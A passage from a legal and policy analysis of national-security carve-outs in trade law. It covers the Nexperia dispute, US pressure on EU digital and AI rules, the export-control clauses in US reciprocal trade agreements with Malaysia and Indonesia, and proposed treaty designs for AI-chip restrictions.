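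The exceptions in trade agreements gave the Netherlands almost no protection. Its order concerned the management of a company that owned factories, which WTO rules barely cover. If China had found a WTO claim, perhaps that the order restricted exports of production equipment, the Dutch would have struggled to defend the order under Article XXI. They had justified it by a possible future shortage of chips for cars and consumer electronics, which is neither a present emergency nor a matter of military supply.

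The European Union could have challenged China's export block under GATT Article XI. The EU and China are both members of the MPIA, so the ruling would have been final, but it would have come years too late for carmakers that had only a few weeks' supply of chips.

The way out came largely from the Busan truce, in which China promised the United States that it would let trade from Nexperia's Chinese factories resume. Beijing and Washington informed the Dutch government, which welcomed the news in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025). Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it, and called China's steps to restore supplies "a show of goodwill".

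Karremans's second reason was that Nexperia showed no sign of continuing the behaviour that had led to the order. That may be true, because the court had already removed the chief executive. But the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) puts the talks with China and the resumption of supplies first, and Karremans seems unlikely to have acted on the same day without them.

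China did not get everything it wanted. If its aim was to restore Wingtech's control of Nexperia, the export block had not achieved that after more than a year. The court measures stayed in place, and a minister had no power to lift them as part of a deal. In November 2026 the court tightened them, threatening Wingtech with penalties of up to €300 million if it obstructed Nexperia's business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Wingtech's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 93% lower than a year earlier.

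The Dutch had intervened to keep production and know-how in Europe, but they ended up with a company split in two, and the suspension did not reunite it. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) warned on the day the suspension was announced that supplies would not fully recover unless its Chinese units co-operated. The European side stopped sending wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, to Dongguan, and the Chinese side found other suppliers. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others for setting up a rival supply chain.

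Wingtech has also said it could bring a claim under an investment treaty, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). A tribunal would judge that claim under the treaty between China and the Netherlands, so the Dutch government might have to pay compensation even if its defence at the WTO succeeded.

### Tariff threats and the EU's digital rules

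The United States has objected to three European laws in particular. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms treat competitors and customers, the Digital Services Act governs how platforms handle illegal content, and the AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risks. Washington relied on threats instead of challenging these laws at the WTO. In a WTO case, the EU could invoke the general exceptions for public order, privacy or safety if Washington established a breach.

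In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that raised the possibility of tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations. In August he threatened countries that kept such rules with "substantial" additional tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. The threat to restrict chips damaged the American position on Article XXI, because a government that would withhold chips from a country for fining Google is not restricting them only for its essential security.

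Other threats targeted particular sectors. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in Brussels that November that Europe could get a better deal on steel and aluminium if it reconsidered its digital rules. In December USTR named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and DHL, that had no part in writing the rules but might face fees or restrictions in America.

The EU gave up little on the laws that Washington disliked most. In the summer 2025 trade deal, it promised not to adopt network usage fees, which would have made large American platforms pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic, but it refused to negotiate over existing laws. In September it fined Google €2.95 billion under its ordinary competition rules, and in December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. American pressure may have affected the timing of the Google fine. Reuters reported that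 the Commission delayed the decision for several days while it waited for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars.

The EU did delay part of the AI Act. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2027 for most such systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

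Pressure from Washington may have contributed to the delay. In July 2025 the Commission insisted that there would be no pause, but it changed its mind within four months. In that time it signed a trade deal and received several new threats. American officials and technology companies had lobbied against the Act.

But the EU had its own reasons, some of which predated Trump's return to office. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission in September 2024 that overlapping regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were also badly late, so companies would have had to guess what the law required.

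The choice of rules to postpone also suggests that the Commission was not mainly trying to satisfy Washington. If it had been, it would more likely have started with the platform laws or the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties fall most directly on American developers such as OpenAI and Google, but they took effect in August 2025 as planned, and the 2026 agreement left them in place. The postponed duties fall on a much wider group that includes European banks, employers and manufacturers.

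So tariff pressure probably made the delay easier to propose and perhaps brought it forward, but European industry and the missing standards look sufficient to explain most of it. The Commission's records of why it changed its mind between July and November 2025 would help settle this. Canada is a clearer example of retreat. In June 2025 it cancelled its digital services tax hours before the first payments were due, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

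American threats also became harder to carry out. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down most of the administration's tariffs, so the administration had to rely more on slower procedures that require an investigation. When Washington proposed its overcapacity tariffs in November, the EU called the American report behind them "absurd" (Ma, 2026, *US urged to fully implement consensus reached by two countries' leaders*). The Straits Times reports that people familiar with the plan told Bloomberg the new tariffs would not push total rates above those already agreed with the EU and China. A country has little reason to change its laws to avoid the return of tariffs it has already accepted.

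### Which measures gave way

| Measure | Carve-out available | Sector hit | Cost of the retaliation | Did the measure change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, from October 2022 | GATT Article XXI, doubtful for civilian buyers | Gallium, germanium, antimony, rare earths | About $3.4 billion of GDP for a full gallium and germanium ban; far higher estimates for rare earths | Core rules kept and tightened; H20 and H200 sales allowed |
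| US affiliates rule, September 2025 | GATT Article XXI, with the same doubt | Rare earths and products containing them | No reliable figure; China suspended most of the new controls before they applied | Suspended after six weeks and still suspended |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | GATT Article XXI, with the same doubt | None by late November 2026 | None so far | No |
| Dutch order on Nexperia, September 2025 | Weak at the WTO; possible separate investment claim | Chips for cars | About $1 billion for Honda alone | Suspended after seven weeks; court measures remain |
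| EU digital and AI rules | General exceptions, if there is a breach | Threats against steel, cars and services | No separate figure | Fines continued; some AI Act duties postponed, mostly for European reasons |

The quality of the legal defence does not explain these results. Washington could invoke the same doubtful exception for all three of its measures, yet it suspended one and kept the others. The EU probably had the best legal position, and it conceded little to Washington. But other governments had no ruling to consult, and there is no sign that the strength of the EU's case influenced the threats.

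How easily a government could reverse a measure seems to matter more. The affiliates rule and the Dutch order were both a few weeks old, and an agency or a single minister could suspend them without a vote. The Dutch court's measures, the EU's platform laws and the older chip controls had the support of courts, legislatures or a large political following. The pattern may be partly because governments offer to give up the measures they value least, and five measures are too few to separate the two explanations.

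The speed of the damage also mattered. China's gallium ban had been in place for eleven months before the truce and had done little on its own to change US policy, while shortages of magnets and car chips stopped factories within weeks. Gallium buyers could draw on stocks or find indirect suppliers, but a carmaker cannot finish a car that is missing even one small chip, and its government quickly learns of the problem.

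## Agreements that oblige partners to adopt export controls

American export controls are less effective if companies in other countries sell the target what American companies may not, or pass on chips they have bought. Since October 2025, the United States has used trade agreements to address this problem. In its Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, it offered lower rates under the emergency tariffs that President Trump had announced in April 2025, and its partners promised, among many other things, to copy American security restrictions. Like the GATT's security exception, these agreements leave the United States free to act for its own security, but they may also oblige its partners to match the restrictions it imposes for that purpose.

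### What Malaysia signed

Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Article 5.1, on imports, applies when the United States restricts a good or service from a third country and considers the restriction "relevant" to its economic or national security. Once the United States notifies Malaysia of the restriction, Malaysia must adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect", or agree on a timeline for one, "to address a shared economic or national security concern".

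This is much looser than Article XXI of the GATT. The American measure only has to be relevant to security rather than necessary for it, and economic security is enough. The 2018 steel duties, which failed under Article XXI, would qualify easily. If the United States raised its duties on Chinese steel and notified Malaysia, Malaysia would have to restrict Chinese steel too, unless it could deny sharing the concern.

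Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to make sure that its companies do not "backfill" them, which means supplying what American companies no longer can. Malaysia also has a softer duty to cooperate "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List. The words "in force" could mean the controls of October 2025 or whatever controls the United States has at any given time. The second reading is more natural, since a fixed set of controls would soon be out of date, but it commits Malaysia to rules that did not exist when it signed. In return, the United States "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its own export controls, so Malaysia has no right to easier licences.

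Under Article 5.3, if Malaysia signs a new bilateral trade agreement with a country that jeopardises "essential U.S. interests", and talks fail to resolve American concerns, the United States may end its own agreement with Malaysia and restore the April 2025 tariff, which was 24% for Malaysia. According to *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), from Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI), this does not affect existing agreements such as the one among south-east Asian countries.

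### Indonesia and Taiwan

Indonesia's agreement of February 2026 contains a softer version of Article 5.1. The shared concern must be one "identified by the Parties", so Indonesia can avoid the duty by declining to identify it. Malaysia's text does not specify who decides whether a concern is shared. But Malaysia can ask for a timeline, an option Indonesia's text lacks.

In other respects Indonesia promised as much as Malaysia or more. Like Malaysia, it must align with American export controls, although its text omits the words "all unilateral". It must set up a system for screening foreign investment, while Malaysia only has to "explore" one. Either side can leave the Indonesian agreement with 30 days' notice, compared with 180 days for Malaysia's. The shorter period lets Indonesia leave sooner if it dislikes a control, but gives its exporters less warning if the United States leaves.

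The agreement with Taiwan, also of February 2026, offers a clearer reward. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* describes a January 2026 memorandum that confirms preferential treatment for Taiwan in the American tariff investigation of semiconductors, in view of its "economic and national security alignment". The fact sheet also describes general commitments to cooperate on economic and national security. It mentions no duty to copy American export controls, though fact sheets omit many details. Taiwan promised not to subsidise public enterprises that produce goods, but kept an ordinary carve-out for certain purposes, including protecting its essential security.

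### Whether Article 7.1 would let Malaysia refuse

Suppose the United States banned Chinese-made servers on security grounds and asked Malaysia to do the same. Malaysia might refuse and cite Article 7.1, in which both governments "recognize their rights and obligations under the WTO agreements". The article expressly includes provisions that reflect a member's "sovereign rights to protect essential security".

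Malaysia's best argument rests more on its WTO obligations than on its rights. Under the GATT, it may not single out Chinese goods for a ban unless an exception applies, and an American concern about Chinese servers is not automatically an essential security interest of Malaysia's. Malaysia also has no emergency in its relations with China. It could therefore argue that the United States accepted that Malaysia need not break these obligations when it recognised them. The wording gives this argument some support. Article 2.2, on technical standards, recognises the two countries' WTO rights and obligations "with respect to each other". Article 7.1 omits those words, so it seems to include Malaysia's obligations to China.

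The United States would reply that Article XXI excuses breaches of the GATT, while Malaysia's duty to match American measures comes from a different treaty. The negotiators could have imported the WTO exceptions into that treaty, much as Article 2.7 "incorporates" the services commitments Malaysia makes to other countries, but in Article 7.1 they only recognised existing rights. It would also be odd if Article 7.1 cancelled the duties in Section 5, since almost any measure Malaysia copied would discriminate against some third country. The United States could even argue that the reference to essential security helps Malaysia comply, because it confirms that Malaysia may invoke Article XXI if China complains.

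The American argument is stronger on the security exception. The argument from obligations is harder to answer, and a tribunal might reconcile the two treaties by requiring Malaysia to copy only the measures that WTO law would let it adopt. That would excuse Malaysia from much of Article 5.1, since it could rarely show that it shared American fears about imports.

The Malaysian government has not relied on Article 7.1 in its main public explanations. MITI maintains that Article 5.1 applies only when a concern is shared, that the two governments must talk first, and that Malaysia would act under its own laws. Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, told parliament that these "guardrails" protected the national interest. The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns* (2025) reports that his predecessor Azmin Ali, by then in opposition,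 replied by calling Article 5.1 the agreement's "most damaging clause". Azmin said that if Washington blocked imports from China or Russia, Malaysia would have to do the same even if this harmed its economy.

Azmin's reading leaves out the word "shared", and the government is probably right that Malaysia could use that word to refuse. But the government's case is much weaker on export controls. MITI maintained in its November 2025 statement, *Sovereignty Maintained, Due Process Observed in Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, that Article 5.2 also applies only to shared concerns, but the sentence that obliges Malaysia to align with American controls contains no such condition. That sentence does say Malaysia will act "through its domestic regulatory process", but the phrase most naturally describes the procedure for aligning and doesn't make alignment optional.

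### Retaliation without a tribunal

The agreement provides no tribunal to settle these disagreements. Under Article 7.4, a government that thinks the other has broken a promise may "take action in accordance with applicable domestic law", though it should first seek consultations "when practicable". Article 7.4 has no equivalent of the WTO's limits on the amount and sector of retaliation, so if Malaysia failed to copy a chip control, the United States could put a duty on Malaysian rubber.

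The United States can add tariffs without alleging a breach, because the same article lets either government do so to remedy unfair trade practices, to deal with import surges, or "to protect its economic or national security". Wong Chen, who chaired the Malaysian parliament's committee on international trade and belonged to Anwar's party, objected that people who sign an agreement "expect finality".

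Both countries have these powers on paper, but Malaysia has much less leverage to use them. By the ministry's figures, Malaysia exported RM198.65 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, out of RM325 billion in total trade between the two countries, which implies imports of about RM126 billion. The United States is also Malaysia's largest export market. An American threat to enforce Article 5.2 would therefore be credible, while Malaysia could do little if the United States raised its tariffs.

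Malaysia could still bring a complaint to the WTO. Article 2.12 stops each country from bringing WTO challenges against certain tax breaks for the other's exporters, which implies that they may challenge other measures. But the United States could appeal any ruling to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

### After the Supreme Court's ruling

When the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, it removed much of what the United States had offered in these agreements. The United States had announced the Indonesian deal on 19 February, and within days its promise of a 19% rate was moot, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The threat in Article 5.3 of the Malaysian agreement also lost force, because it refers to a tariff set by the emergency order of April 2025.

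The United States soon imposed other tariffs. A temporary global rate of 10% expired on 24 July, and the same day the United States imposed duties of 10% to 12.5% on 60 economies over forced labour, Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026) reports. Malaysia got the 10% rate, which Yusof's *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (2026) reports depends on labour reforms that Malaysia has promised. Malaysia promised in its agreement with the United States to ban imports made with forced labour, so signing may have helped it even though the agreement was not in force.

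Article 5.2 will not bind Malaysia until the agreement takes effect, 60 days after both governments certify that they have finished their legal procedures. Malaysia had little reason to hurry, since its trade with the United States grew by 10.1% in the first four months of 2026 (The Star, *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament*, 2026). Five opposition MPs had also sued the government over the agreement, and in June the government asked the court to strike out the case (The Star, *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal*, 2026). In July the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, promised to consult MPs before the government decided on ratification (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026).

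Malaysia has nonetheless tried to hold the United States to its commitments under the agreement. The overcapacity tariffs that the United States proposed in November 2026 would raise the total tariff on Malaysian goods from 10% to 28%. Johari replied that the agreement includes a commitment not to exceed 19% (Free Malaysia Today, *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari*, 2026). Malaysia plans to negotiate on this basis until March 2027 (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027*, 2026).

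Johari's argument would be hard to win even if the agreement were in force. Article 1.1 fixes only the "reciprocal" tariff, and Article 7.4 allows additional tariffs against unfair trade practices, which is how Washington would describe overcapacity. The 19% figure may still be useful in negotiations, because American officials want other governments to believe that signing brings some benefit.

### Malaysia, Indonesia and the chip rule

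Despite their agreements, both countries are among the five listed in the American chip rule of November 2026, which requires a licence to ship advanced chips to them. The United States had promised only that it "may" take cooperation into account, and it could point out that Malaysia had not ratified its agreement.

Malaysia first told its data centres to comply with the US AI chip rules. Johari announced this on 18 November and said Malaysia would inform all 117 approved projects, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia had a lot to lose because it had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia also asked Washington to explain the rules on licences and on serving third parties.

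Anwar then accepted in an interview that Washington could forbid American companies to export to China, because "that is the agreement you have with your company". But he said this would not stop Malaysia from working with Chinese companies (quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026)). On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would not accept a similar condition on companies from China or elsewhere (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). This condition is not among the main terms of the November rule, which concerns chips going into Malaysia, so Anwar may have been describing wider negotiations.

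Anwar's position falls well short of Article 5.2. A government that aligns with a foreign export control makes it part of its own law and applies it to all companies in its territory. Anwar proposes to monitor American companies' compliance with US rules while leaving Chinese companies free to supply China, which looks like the backfilling Malaysia promised to prevent.

On 6 December Anwar asked two ministers to assess how US chip restrictions would affect chipmakers and their tens of thousands of workers. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he had raised the matter with Singapore and hoped to raise it with Indonesia, because a common position among south-east Asian countries "strengthens our arguments". But each government also has a reason to seek its own deal.

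Indonesia may already be doing so. It reviewed the rule's likely effects, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026), and its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, then announced three measures in response (Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026)). By 1 December the United States was ready to cooperate with Indonesia on secure AI exports, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026).

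### Whether partners will comply

Supporters of these clauses consider them an improvement on vaguer promises to cooperate. Geoff Gertz, a former Biden administration official, believes the Malaysian and Cambodian agreements contain the most detailed economic security commitments yet in any binding trade agreement. He and Emily Kilcrease of CNAS had already argued for moving trade policy in this direction. But Gertz calls the blanket duty to match American tariffs and export controls "overly ambitious/impractical". He would prefer a process for deciding when Malaysia should align and what it would get in return.

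*Economic and National Security Provisions in U.S. Trade Agreements*, an International Economic Law and Policy Blog post that quotes Gertz at length, casts doubt on whether partners will keep their promises. Malaysia and Cambodia may lack the resources to comply, may give way under pressure from China, or may have signed in the hope that nobody would enforce the text. The post also raises the question of what threat the clauses are meant to address, since a rule about China may be a poor answer to a broader problem. American administrations disagree about who their allies are, it warns, so a formal commitment made to one administration may not suit the next. Two decades ago, Washington made cooperation on matters such as the Iraq war a condition for negotiating free trade agreements, and the post questions whether that made the United States safer.

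Malaysia's experience partly supports the doubts about resources. Johari told parliament that "we don't even know who are importing these chips" and asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). A government without that information cannot stop re-exports, whatever agreements it has signed. The United States could provide it fairly easily by sharing its licensing records.

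But Malaysia did act when the American demand was specific. In November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, along with six affiliates. The News International reports that Malaysia ordered its data centres not to host these companies, rent them computing power or do any other business with them. Article 5.2 calls for this kind of cooperation but was not in force when Malaysia acted. Malaysia more likely acted because its data centres need American chips and could lose access to them.

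If so, the clause adds little to the power the United States already has over its chips. It might matter more for goods that Malaysia can get elsewhere, because the United States cannot withhold the supply. A fairer test would compare Malaysia with a neighbour that faces the same chip rule but never promised to align. If both cooperated equally, the promise probably made no difference.

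## Legal designs for an enforceable carve-out

An enforceable carve-out has to stop the government using it from passing off ordinary protectionism as security or safety, and stop other governments from punishing a proper use by withholding minerals or raising tariffs on cars. Most clauses attempt only the first. GATT Articles XX and XXI set conditions for the government invoking them but don't address what its trading partners may do in unrelated sectors. Governments and scholars have developed five main designs, some of which do more about retaliation than others.

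### Review by a tribunal on stated criteria

WTO panels already check whether there is an emergency, whether the government is acting in good faith, and whether the measure is plausibly linked to the security interest it claims. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, object that this approach focuses mostly on when a government acts and hardly considers how. As a result, panels can allow a protectionist measure that coincides with a crisis and reject a genuine security measure taken at another time. They would have panels look more closely at whether the chosen instrument suits the stated aim.

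Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues use the example of an imaginary country, Patria, that worries about its supply of semiconductors. If Patria wants a minimum level of production at home, a subsidy is better than a tariff, because it raises output by the same amount and local buyers can still import at the world price. If Patria wants to depend less on imports, the tariff is better, because it also reduces what people buy from abroad. With the paper's simple supply and demand curves, a tariff of 10 cuts imports by 10 units and a subsidy of 10 by only 5. If Patria wants to deprive an enemy of income, a subsidy does little, but a ban on the enemy's goods may work.

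A treaty could require a government to state the aim of a measure and let a tribunal check whether the measure fits that aim. The American steel duties of 2018 would have done badly on this test. The US Commerce Department was worried about domestic capacity in an emergency, and a subsidy could have preserved that capacity without raising the price of steel for American carmakers. But the test would not establish a government's motive. By the same reasoning, a subsidy would also work better than duties for a government that only wanted to favour its steelmakers, so such a government might pass the test by choosing a subsidy.

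Maruyama and Wolff agree with the United States that rulings on security are futile, and think the rulings so far reward escalation. The United States lost a case over a label on goods from Hong Kong, a mild measure, but might have won if it had declared that it was in a state of hostilities with China. Criteria based on fit would remove that incentive, since a mild measure could pass without a crisis. But such criteria would not make a losing government comply or protect a winning one from retaliation in another sector.

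### A list that prevails over trade duties

Governments can also agree in advance on what a carve-out covers. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the USMCA replaced in 2020, did this for environmental treaties. Under Article 104 (reproduced in International Trade Administration, 2023), the "specific trade obligations" in treaties on endangered species, the ozone layer and hazardous waste prevailed over NAFTA wherever the two conflicted. An annex added two bilateral agreements, and the three governments could agree in writing to add more. However, if a government could comply in several equally effective and reasonably available ways, it had to choose the one least inconsistent with NAFTA. As long as it met this condition, Canada could restrict trade in ivory as the endangered species treaty required, without proving that the restriction was necessary.

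The WTO's waiver for conflict diamonds works in a similar way. According to the White House (2003), the waiver lifted three GATT provisions, on most-favoured-nation treatment, export and import bans, and the even-handed use of such bans. It covered only measures that were consistent with the Kimberley Process and necessary to stop trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the Process. The American law that implements the scheme remains in force only while the president certifies that a waiver or similar decision is in effect.

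For AI, the obvious list to borrow comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export control group founded in 1996. Its members meet each year in Vienna and agree by consensus on two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The dual-use list already includes some high-performance computers and chipmaking equipment.

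The Arrangement would not fit NAFTA's formula, because each member decides for itself whether and how to control the listed items, which leaves no trade obligations that could prevail over a trade agreement. An AI clause would have to provide that a government may restrict a listed item, which is a much wider permission than NAFTA's. The lists also cover only which items to control, while most of the dispute over chips is about which destinations they can go to. China, the main target of the chip controls, does not belong to the Arrangement and did not help write its lists.

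The consensus rule is a further problem. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia, a member, has impeded updates since it invaded Ukraine, and that other members have had to adopt controls outside the Arrangement. They cannot expel Russia because the rules contain no expulsion procedure. The Kimberley Process has had the same problem. The UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024) accused Russia of abusing the consensus rule to block discussion of the war. A year later, *Kimberley Process* (2025), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), regretted that the annual meeting had ended without consensus. The Kimberley scheme can still be useful without updates because diamonds change little from year to year, but a list of AI chips that was not updated would soon cover ordinary office hardware and omit newer chips.

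The parties could copy the entries from the international regimes' control lists without adopting the regimes' procedure for amending them, and let a technical committee revise the thresholds by a large majority. China might accept internationally agreed items more easily than purely American ones, since it complained at the WTO that the American list goes well beyond the international regimes. But the list would initially exclude the American additions, and Washington would have to win votes to include them.

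### Rebalancing without review

Maruyama and Wolff, both former general counsels of USTR, offer more than one version of their plan to replace review with a right to withdraw concessions. In one, a country whose trade suffers complains to the WTO, and the director-general immediately appoints a panel. The panel has 60 days to reach a preliminary finding on whether the measure has harmed the complainant's trade and by how much. The two governments then try to agree on compensation. If they fail, the injured country may suspend trade concessions of equal value, with relief running from the date of the preliminary finding.

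Another version copies GATT Article XXVIII, under which a government that wants to take back a tariff promise gives notice, negotiates compensation and accepts equal withdrawals by others if the talks fail. The injured country could retaliate after about 60 days without first going to a panel, which would sit only if the government that had invoked security thought the retaliation excessive. Maruyama and Wolff suggest that willing members could start without amending WTO rules, through an arrangement modelled on the MPIA. They describe this version for import restrictions, and it is less clear how it would work for a ban on exporting chips.

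The drafting history supports them. In 1947 John Leddy, the American delegate who warned against too wide an exception, also told the other delegates that nobody could challenge a proper security measure as a violation. But he thought a country harmed by such a measure should be able to seek "redress of some kind". A working party took the same view in January 1948. This suggests that the drafters wanted some outside check, as the panels have held, but it is unclear whether they meant a ruling on legality or only a remedy for lost trade.

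Maruyama and Wolff's plan caps retaliation at the value of the harm, as assessed by a panel. If the panel values the harm at $2 billion, counter-duties worth $5 billion are a breach. But the plan also gives the harmed country a right to impose $2 billion of counter-duties, even if the original measure was entirely justified. It calculates retaliation the same way whether a government is keeping missile components from an enemy or sheltering its steelmakers. Maruyama and Wolff can answer that major trading countries already retaliate without permission, and that automatic permission will make governments think twice about weak security claims.

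CSIS's *Straight to Rebalancing?* argues that the existing procedure for non-violation complaints could not serve this purpose. No such complaint has succeeded at the WTO, partly because the complainant must show that it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure, and every member has always known about Article XXI. Scholars also disagree about whether a successful complainant may retaliate. Most awkwardly for the United States, the procedure applies only if a panel finds that the measure does not break the rules, so a panel would still have to examine its legality. CSIS concludes that the plan would need an amendment and would amount to a loophole, signalling to members that it is "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

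The American proposal of December 2024 avoids most of these obstacles by agreement. As quoted in *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures*, the complainant promises not to challenge the security claim and the respondent promises not to contest the harm, so the arbitrator decides only the amount. Two of its terms would be important for chips. The complainant may suspend only tariff concessions, so the arbitrator could not authorise it to withhold minerals. The respondent's promise also lapses if the complainant has already "resorted to countermeasures", which gives the complainant a reason to wait for the arbitrator's decision before retaliating.

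China could get around both terms by restricting gallium and calling the restriction its own security measure, and no panel could review that claim. The United States would then have a right to rebalance, and both countries would pay higher tariffs in addition to losing the chips and the minerals.

### A promise not to retaliate

Article 13 of the WTO's Agreement on Agriculture, known as the peace clause, instead restricted members' right to complain. From 1995 until the end of 2003, members agreed not to bring certain complaints against farm subsidies that stayed within agreed limits. The clause did not protect American cotton subsidies from Brazil's complaint, because the panel found that they had risen above the 1992 level that it allowed. In 2013 members made a similar promise about developing countries' public food stocks.

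But a peace clause stops lawsuits, and a country can retaliate in other sectors without suing. A closer precedent is the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement by Canada and the United States on Section 232 Duties* (2019), which ended the two countries' dispute over steel and aluminium. If imports of a steel or aluminium product surged, the importing country could, after consultations, impose a duty on it of 25% for steel or 10% for aluminium. The exporting country would then "retaliate only in the affected sector". USTR presented the deal as great news for American farmers, whom Canada's earlier counter-duties had hit.

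Canada gave up the right to choose other targets "for maximum political leverage", as the Canadian law firm BLG (2019) noted. In return, the United States lifted its duties. Any government asked for such a promise will also want something in return. The trigger was also vague, since the text does not define a "meaningful" surge, as the law firm White & Case pointed out.

Canada kept the promise the first time it was tested. In August 2020 the United States reimposed a 10% duty on some Canadian aluminium, and Canada prepared C$3.6 billion of counter-duties on aluminium and products containing it. The United States withdrew its duty before they took effect. In March 2025, when the United States imposed 25% duties on steel and aluminium from all countries, Canada's response also covered computers and sports equipment. By then the United States had bypassed the procedure for surges, so Canada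 could hardly be expected to keep its side of the agreement.

That history shows that a bare promise is weak because the only penalty for breaking it is more retaliation. The counterargument is that a clear promise makes a breach easy to see. Anyone can check whether a published list of duties includes laptops, while it is much harder to catch a customs officer who leaves lobsters on the tarmac.

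### Taking a subject away from tribunals

In 2011 the tobacco company Philip Morris used an investment treaty to challenge Australia's law on plain cigarette packaging. The claim failed, but only after four years. Article 29.5 of the CPTPP lets each government block such claims against its tobacco controls, even after an investor has filed one. Other governments can still bring a case against those controls.

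The clause works because tobacco companies, unlike governments, cannot impose tariffs in retaliation when they lose access to a tribunal. Maruyama and Wolff consider a similar opt-out for security, in which a government could shield its own security measures from all challenges by giving up the right to challenge other governments' security measures. They reject it because injured countries would take it as an invitation to over-retaliate. The American proposal of March 2026 to end panel review has the same defect.

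Removing jurisdiction makes more sense where the danger is a lawsuit. If the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands had removed jurisdiction over chip-supply measures, the Dutch government would not have to worry about Wingtech's threatened claim over Nexperia, though it would still have faced China's export block.

### A short clause for AI

A clause could take the list from NAFTA, the sector-wide restraint from the steel deal with Canada, and a penalty of limited size from Maruyama and Wolff. In plain words, it might read:

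1. A government may restrict the export of any item in the Annex, or its remote use from abroad, to protect its security or public safety. The Annex describes items by measurable performance. A technical committee updates it each year by a three-quarters vote.
2. The government must notify the other parties by the day the restriction takes effect, naming the items, the danger and the users concerned. It may not favour its own companies over foreign ones that pose the same risk, or charge more for a licence than the licence costs to process.
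3. While a restriction complies with paragraphs 1 and 2, no party may answer it with a restriction, duty or deliberate delay in any sector. A new measure against the same government within six months counts as an answer unless the party that took it shows another cause.
4. Any party may ask three independent experts whether a measure complies with paragraphs 1 to 3, and what loss it has caused. The experts do not judge whether a restriction is necessary. They report within 45 days, and nobody may appeal.
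5. If a measure does not comply, each injured party may withdraw tariff concessions equal to its loss until the measure ends. A party that breaks paragraph 3 also loses the protection of this clause for its own restrictions during that time.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons provides a precedent for this speed. Wasil and colleagues describe how one member can demand an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, which the inspected country cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's council can stop the inspection. The experts on AI would mostly read published rules and product specifications, so 45 days should be enough. The penalty in paragraph 5 may not secure compliance, however. The same organisation suspended Syria's rights in 2021 for using chemical weapons, and Syria still did not comply.

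### Trying it on two cases

If the United States and China were both parties and the United States adopted something like its remote-access rule of November 2026, nobody would have to argue about whether a data centre in Malaysia supplies an army, because the chips would be in the Annex and the clause covers remote use. Two American practices would still cause problems under paragraph 2. The United States exempts companies with American headquarters from the licence requirement in five countries, and it would have to justify this by a lower risk of diversion. It also imposes a 25% charge on H200 sales, which it would have to drop to bring those sales under the clause.

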